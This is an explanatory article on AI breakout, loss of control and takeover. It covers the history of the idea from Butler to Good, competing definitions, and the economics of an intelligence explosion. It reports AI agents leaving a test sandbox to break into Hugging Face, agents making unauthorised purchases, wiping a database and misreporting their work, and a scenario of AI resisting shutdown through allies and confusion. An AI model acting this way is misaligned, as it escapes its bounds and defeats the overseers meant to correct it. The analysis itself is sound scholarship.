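# AI breakout and the transition to a machine-dominated society

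## Background: where the idea comes from and where AI stands

In an AI breakout, the capabilities of artificial intelligence rise so fast that people can no longer control the systems they have built. A transition to a machine-dominated society is a wider change, sudden or gradual, after which machines rather than people decide what happens. A breakout could cause this transition, but so could a slow handover in which no single system escapes human control. Writers have speculated about machine rule since the age of steam. Breakout became a practical concern only in the last few years, as companies began to build systems that do long stretches of skilled work on their own, including part of the work of building the next system.

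### What the words mean

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes how a method called deep learning produces these numbers, which nobody writes by hand. The model consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, or "weight". When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does a little better.

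Training starts with pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task. Developers then adapt it for use, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and have found that models can solve harder problems when given more computing time for these steps.

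A model on its own only produces outputs. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the agent stops without finishing it. Much of the worry about control concerns agents because they can act on their mistakes. An agent can buy the wrong plane ticket, for example, rather than just give bad advice about flights.

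A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. In California law, according to the California Department of Technology's page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to perform that many. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Because computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a threshold that identifies the leading models one year may not do so the next, the department must recommend every year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

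Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at almost every intellectual task. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they can only play chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of general-purpose models "jagged", meaning that a model can do expert work on one task and do badly on another that looks no harder to a person. A system with jagged abilities could still escape human control if it were strong at the relevant skills, such as breaking into computers or persuading people.

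Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Suppose a shop trains a customer-service chatbot on the ratings that customers leave after each chat. The shop wants the chatbot to solve problems. But a chatbot that flatters customers, and promises refunds the shop will never pay, can earn the same ratings, and the training will strengthen that behaviour just as readily. There is no malfunction in such a case, since the chatbot does very well what the training rewarded. Nor would more capability help. A cleverer chatbot would be better at getting high ratings, by whatever means. (The word "pursues" implies nothing about consciousness or feelings, only that the system's behaviour reliably heads towards some result.)

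### The first statements of machine rule

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. In Butler's account, makers kept the designs that were useful to people and dropped the rest, much as natural selection does in nature. Each improvement gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to be for them what intellect had been for the human race.

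Butler thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy, but he did not imagine a revolt. Machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, probably in more comfort than before. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If this was impossible because people could no longer do without their machines, he argued, their servitude had already begun.

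The letter is at least half a joke, and its central step, from dependence on machines to subjection to them, is weak. People would starve without wheat, but it does not govern them. Butler needed some reason to think that machines would come to make decisions, and he had only a hint of one in 1863, from devices such as the governor that holds a steam engine at a steady speed.

Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865. The argument then grew into three chapters of that novel, which came out in 1872. Its narrator visits a country that wrecked most of its machinery after a civil war over machines. *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise within the novel, contains the argument that persuaded the country to destroy its machines. The treatise's fictional author fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something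 very different", rather than any existing machine, and he wants to stop the process while people still can. He also doubts that human moral influence will keep machines in check, because he would not trust the moral sense of any machine.

The treatise also addresses the objection that machines must remain servants because they exist only by serving people. The author replies that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. Butler then has a second Erewhonian argue that machines are extra limbs rather than a rival race, a spade being simply a longer forearm. Much of the present dispute about AI is still between these two views. A tool extends the power of whoever holds it, and it remains a limb in this sense as long as a person decides how it is used.

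Electronic computers existed by 1951, when Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, lists the talk under the potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect them "to take control" at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon* as a picture of what this would be like.

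Turing added a different route to the outcome Butler described. His machines come out on top because they think better than people, whether or not anyone depends on them. In another broadcast that year, he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. He gave no real argument that machines that think better would also rule, and among people the cleverest are not usually in charge.

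The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw that people could lose control of machines simply because the machines were faster, even if they never became cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that people may not understand how a machine performs a task until long after it has finished, by which time even sound criticism may be useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. He concluded that human understanding of machines should develop in step with what the machines can do.

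I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied the mechanism that Turing had left vague. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this feedback loop the "intelligence explosion". (Muehlhauser traces the idea, though not the name, to a 1959 paper by Good.) Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

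This condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. The machine's advice is worth having only if it is already aligned, and people would have to judge that about something far cleverer than themselves. Good identified the problem that most of the later literature is about, but most of his paper concerns how brains store and recall meaning.

Good was optimistic, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He admitted that the figure might be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

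B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied with a guess that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost. Bowden's comparison looks weaker today because a developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies.

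Good was right about a surprising amount but badly wrong about the date. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language easily, which fairly describes the models that companies train now. Until it arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together. Later writers, including Vernor Vinge and Kevin Warwick in the 1990s, wrote about the same idea, when there was still no machine that came close to meeting Good's definition.

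### AI at the end of 2026

The machines have since become much more like the ones Good had in mind. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. Some of that code goes into new AI systems, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) counts among the early, partial examples of AI automating its own development. The change is easiest to see in mathematics. The notable achievement of 2025 was a gold-medal performance on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, was the most famous open problem in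 mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs a day later. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. No readable version of the Riemann proof exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not why. This is a harmless case of Wiener's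 gap between performance and understanding, because a program can check the proof line by line. No program can do that for a business plan, a military recommendation or the design of the next AI model.

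## What counts as a breakout

"Breakout" has no settled definition in writing about AI. Authors use it for at least four kinds of event: a sudden jump in capability, a system acting outside the bounds people set for it, one actor gaining a decisive advantage over all others, and a state secretly breaking an agreement not to build superintelligence. Each can happen without the others, so an example of one is weak evidence that another is coming.

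### Four events with one name

The most dramatic jump in capability would be an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. A smaller jump came in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that language models still use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. Better algorithms normally cut this by a factor of about three each year, so the transformer brought nearly two years of progress at once. But nobody lost control of the models built on it, Google itself made the design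 public, and there was no agreement on AI to break.

An AI system can also act outside its bounds without being especially capable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe how Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. The purchase was a nuisance, but it involved no leap in ability and gave nobody power over anyone else.

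An AI system could be beyond human control without escaping from anywhere, although the word "breakout" suggests an escape. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an argument by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. People outside would presumably still read its output and act on it.

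A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the book for the argument that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. A state with such an advantage could end international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and put itself at the top of a hierarchy. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

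Nobody has had this kind of advantage through AI, so any example must be hypothetical. A state could have AI systems that do exactly what its leaders tell them and improve at a steady pace. If its rivals fell a little further behind each year, they could eventually be unable to defend themselves, without any sudden jump in AI capability or any AI disobeying. Scher and colleagues worry about a version of this in which perhaps one to ten people control a perfectly aligned superintelligence.

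The fourth meaning comes from arms control. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the term to the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond a permitted level of AI. They consider a world in which states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any dangerous AI project. The threat works only if rivals can detect the project and respond within the breakout time. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres. But if AI that can automate AI research already exists, the breakout time may be very short even for a country with little computing power.

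The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California classes a company as a frontier developer. It would leave existing chips in place under inspection, and they concede that a country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly. If countries instead scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Inspectors could expose a hidden project, but they couldn't stop a government that openly withdrew from the agreement.

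*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, and examines what happens if one secretly breaks the agreement. The follower starts six months behind. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and the rest from its own research. If it cheats from the first day while the leader keeps its promise, it reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the speed the leader could manage with equally good AI. When the leader restarts on schedule, its computing power has doubled every six months for three years, and it needs less than four months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader reaches that level before the follower does, even though the follower's breakout from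 the agreement was never detected.

Gan's numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real United States and China. Gan also points out that the result depends on what winning means, because a temporary lead could be decisive if the follower found a way to use it in time. Breakout time changes as a pause goes on because computing power keeps growing. A follower that waits two years before cheating can catch up in 5.7 months.

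Writers who warn about an AI breakout often mean a jump in capability and an escape at once. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes researchers who focus on the "sudden breakout" of a powerful, misaligned system from a developer's lab. On its own, the word is most useful for capability that grows beyond people's ability to control it. The transformer doesn't qualify, because people kept control, and neither does Operator's purchase, because no capability had grown beyond human control. This definition is unclear wherever it is unclear what counts as losing control.

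### What it means to lose control

Two definitions have unusually broad backing because large groups of experts and officials developed them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines it as the risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

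The code and the report differ mainly on recovery. If a company loses the ability to direct a model on Monday and regains it on Tuesday by a routine fix, this is a loss of control under the code's wording but not under the report's, because the company had a clear path back. Neither text requires the loss to be irreversible. Stix and colleagues note that the report leaves open whether a case counts if people regain control slowly and at enormous cost, by a path that nobody could see at the start.

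Taken literally, the code covers incidents that already happen. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, but they doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. The code classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one database does not meet these conditions. The narrower reading seems better, though the definition would be clearer if it included these conditions.

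The best definition depends on its purpose. A rule that makes companies report incidents should apply early, because people may learn that there is no path back only after they have tried everything. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, on the other hand, should not count every unauthorised purchase. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broader definition than either text. It includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions, operate beyond their intended scope or subvert a shutdown mechanism. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", and it is unclear from the grammar whether this condition applies to every item or only to the last.

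The European code also lists possible sources of the risk, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full. They include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals. Every source listed is something an AI system has or does. The list omits the possibility that people could gradually stop checking a well-behaved system, forget how to check it, and so lose the ability to direct it.

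Stix and colleagues try to avoid the problem of definition by sorting cases into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these had enough detail for a cost estimate. They then drew two boundaries. An event below the lower boundary, about $1.4 billion of damage, is a "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to stop. That figure, adjusted for inflation, comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which used it to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal even after people take machines offline. "Strict"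 loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main case.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees, bounded and strict.

The scale is useful, but it measures less than its two axes suggest. The axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both, which puts every scenario on a single line. A program that nobody could delete but that did little damage would be classed as a deviation. The study also leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. If machines made all the important decisions and people lived in comfort, the damage in dollars might be nil, even though people would have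 permanently lost control of their future.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the confusion starts earlier, because most writers on loss of control never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they shorten to "set and get goals". In their example, a farmer who cannot cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. The goal also cannot be something that would happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it.

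Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including enough time to react, which was Wiener's concern in 1960. The parts of an organisation, whether human or machine, must have reasonably compatible goals. If AI damages any one of these, people can lose control even if the AI doesn't gain any.

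The definition separates control of AI systems from control of the things that people care about. A hospital might be able to switch off its AI but be unable to treat its patients without it. The hospital is in control by the European code's wording, but it has a serious problem by Chin and colleagues' definition. They add that control is always relative to a level and to a person or group. A firm can lose control of its daily routine and still make the profit it wants, and its workers may not control what the firm controls.

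The drawback of this approach is its breadth. A drought or a bad government also prevents people from getting what they want, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time and requires nothing close to superintelligence. Their definition is not much use for recognising an emergency, but it is much more useful for explaining how machines could come to run a society in which every off switch still works. Butler had this sense of control in mind when he feared for people who can no longer do without their machines.

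### Takeover

A takeover is narrower. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined it in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a situation in which "there are AI systems pursuing goals, and those systems call the shots", just as people do now. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military.

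In a breakout, AI systems make the decisions that matter and people cannot stop them. A breakout does not have to be fast, violent or deadly, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survives.

The comparison with the military is a little loose. No private person can stop the US military, but Congress can cut off its money, which is one reason nobody thinks the generals have taken over. The test is whether people could stop the AI systems by acting together. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument for why even this might fail. An AI system that wanted to prevent a shutdown could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also spread confusion, so that ordinary people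 couldn't tell whether the trouble came from AI, the government or the technology companies.

Takeover is only one form of loss of control. A system that wrecks a power grid and resists removal may do terrible damage without governing anything. A breakout could also stop short of takeover if the systems had no goals that led them to take power, or if people regained control first.

### The Hugging Face incident

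In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Newspapers and Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that an agent had gone rogue. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had basically cheated.

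Woodward is right that this can be explained without imagining a rebellious machine. It is still misalignment, because OpenAI wanted the agents to stay within the limits of the test and they did not. The shop's chatbot that promises refunds to earn high ratings is also misaligned.

The incident was therefore only one of the four kinds of breakout, a system acting outside its bounds. It showed people what the agents could already do, but there was no jump in their capabilities. It gave OpenAI no advantage over its rivals, let alone a decisive one, and there was no agreement against superintelligence for anyone to violate.

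Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably, so the incident meets the literal wording of the European code. It probably does not meet the narrower reading that Stix and colleagues prefer, because a break-in at one company is unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market. It also fits several items in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, provided that the bill does not require harm to humanity for every item. It does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people had a way to regain control. Chan and colleagues see the incident as a small instance of a larger danger, in which more capable systems keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that people struggle to contain.

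The intrusion was a deviation on the scale of degrees, in the same class as Operator's unwanted purchase, unless it caused about $1.4 billion of damage, which would be astonishing for one intrusion. This classification fits the harm but is misleading about the importance, because agents that can break into a technology company have an ability that a careless shopping assistant lacks. A scale in dollars doesn't reflect that ability until it causes expensive damage. Stix and colleagues do allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

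The definition from Chin and colleagues also covers Hugging Face, which the other definitions leave out. OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated during testing, though it kept control of its business as a whole. Hugging Face had never controlled the agents, but it lost control of something it cared about when it failed to keep its private information private.

The incident was far from a takeover by Christiano's definition, since the agents were not in charge of anyone and people could stop them. It was not a full breakout either. OpenAI's containment failed on one occasion, whereas in a full breakout AI systems would have become so capable that people's means of controlling them generally no longer worked.

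### How power could change hands

Definitions of loss of control and takeover leave open how either would happen. Barrett and colleagues find two relevant distinctions in the literature. The first is between a "decisive" loss of control, which is quick and overt, and an "accumulative" one, which builds up through many smaller threats and weaknesses until something triggers it. The second is between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

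Together these give four routes to a machine-dominated society. A breakout would follow one of the sudden routes. Christiano worries, as Gibbs also reports, that AI could go from moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. This worry mostly concerns the sudden route in which AI systems seize power. Gradual disempowerment is the opposite route, in which people slowly lose influence as machines replace them, without the machines seizing it. Seizing power and receiving it can be hard to tell apart, because a persuasive system could talk people into handing it over. Any of the four routes could end in a takeover by Christiano's definition, as long as the systems pursue goals and people can no longer take the power back.

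| | AI systems seize power | People hand over power |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden change** | Within months, AI systems become far more capable than people, resist shutdown and defeat every attempt to stop them. | In a war or a financial crisis, a government lets AI make decisions for which people are too slow, and afterwards cannot take them back. |
| **Gradual change** | Over years, misaligned systems collect money, access and human allies in steps too small to alarm anyone, until people can no longer stop them. | Companies, governments and households give machines one job after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, until people have little influence left. |

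## The argument that AI could improve itself at a rising pace

A breakout is most plausible if AI capabilities start to rise much faster than they do now. The main reason to think they could is Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. A machine could design a slightly better machine, which would need longer to find the next improvement because the easy ones had already been found, and the process would gradually stop.

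The argument therefore depends on three premises: AI can do AI research, better AI enlarges the research workforce, and this workforce improves AI faster than further improvements get harder to find. The first two are fairly safe, at least in outline, and most of the dispute is about the third.

### From research tool to research workforce

AI companies may automate their own research before most other work. Chan and colleagues expect this because the research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is what the companies know better than anyone. Agents already complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, though they sometimes cheat, misreport what they did, or fail at debugging that an experienced person could manage. The first premise is therefore partly true today, but the full argument holds only if it becomes true of nearly all the research.

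The loop could run fastest in software, because a company can use a better training method almost at once, while a better chip takes years to get into production. Most recent work therefore concerns a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and only the programs, data and methods improve.

The second premise depends on a company being able to run many copies of one model. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second and get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier developers employ thousands of human researchers. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more copies. At the current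 pace of improvement, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much.

This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also assumes that more researchers can make up for less talent. Tadepalli (2026) objects to this second assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only total research effort matters, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Millions of mediocre AI researchers might speed up routine work enormously without producing another breakthrough like the transformer.

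The third premise is the weakest because each idea can be discovered only once, and those that remain tend to be harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Other industries have feedback loops too, such as better chips running better chip-design software, but none has led to explosive growth. AI might be different because it could replace the researchers instead of just giving them better tools.

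### The standard model

Most attempts to settle the third premise use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. dA/dt is the speed at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speed-up is smaller because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the percentage growth rate produced by a fixed number of researchers falls as the software improves.

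When humans do the research, L depends little on A. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient gives the company twice as many researchers. Replacing L with A makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β).

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, continues at a constant rate if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had substituted AI for human labour in this way long before the recent economic papers.

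Suppose software efficiency takes six months to double when AI first takes over all the research. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient in every row of this table, but the time they take differs greatly between rows.

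| λ | β | λ/β | 1+λ−β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 6 months | 21 months | 121 months |

The difference between three years and ten comes from swapping two numbers only 0.2 apart, and nobody can measure either number that precisely.

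The table has two middle columns because writers use the letter r for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 under either definition, and the two are always above 1 in the same cases, but an r of 1.2 means something different in each paper. From here on, "returns" means λ/β.

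### How large the returns are

The most-used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting published papers in each field, and output by using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown.

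Their central estimates of the returns run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The highest, 1.89, is for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. In both fields, the data are therefore compatible with a process that slows down.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI would progress if such returns lasted and nothing else slowed it. They use the averages for the three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months AI progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The returns (λ divided by β) are 1.39, lower than in the first row of the table, but progress accelerates more sharply because the strength of the acceleration depends on the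 difference between λ and β. The ratio determines only whether progress speeds up.

A λ of 1.40 is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. (If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.)

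The data have worse problems. Counting only papers on language leaves out work in neighbouring fields, although an important feature of the transformer owes a lot to computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. The method also applies an equation designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year to a workforce that might grow a hundredfold. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

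Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns without counting papers. Software efficiency was roughly tripling every year, while OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of the research budget, the two inputs together grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts the returns at about 0.96. But this method ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise the figure.

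Tadepalli argues that the relevant efficiency is in running AI rather than training it, because the compute needed to run each automated researcher determines how many the chips can support. His estimate of the returns is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which is the lowest central estimate. Chess has some of the best data, because its programs have ratings going back year by year, but it is only one game. Together, the estimates make an explosion a serious possibility, but they do not show that it is more likely than not.

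### Growth towards infinity and the generation time

In the first row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. On a graph, efficiency would climb towards a vertical line, an asymptote, and reach infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become physically infinite, since some limit would stop the process first, but he asks what would make growth head in that direction.

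Ord answers that it would take more than the standard equation suggests. In the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but in practice somebody or something has to design a successor, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares the loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would get louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each round has to travel through the air.

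Ord proves that growth in such steps reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and the total improvement must grow without limit. If every generation takes at least a day, for example, there is no asymptote, however large the improvements are.

Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the job of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

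If no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because training a model takes that long, the series becomes 2, 1, ½, ¼, ¼, ¼ and so on, and its sum grows without limit. After four years and five doublings, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are 512 times as fast. Growth is now an ordinary exponential, with speed increasing 16-fold every year.

Generation times can shrink toward zero without producing an asymptote. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows slowly but without limit. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but the number completed by any date is always finite.

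Ord expects something like the version with a floor. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slow human steps, continue exponentially at machine speed, and level off as it approached some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. People could lose control of AI in a finite explosion, even though Good's critics are right to doubt an infinite one.

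### What could slow the loop down

The equation already includes diminishing returns, since β is above zero in every row of the table. A sceptic therefore has to show more than that ideas get harder to find, because the automated workforce might grow fast enough to make up for it. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth, because ideas get harder to find, slow steps hold up fast ones, and physical resources are limited. He thinks so bold a claim needs strong evidence. The evidence is not strong, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure an explosion will happen, but a weaker reason to think it cannot.

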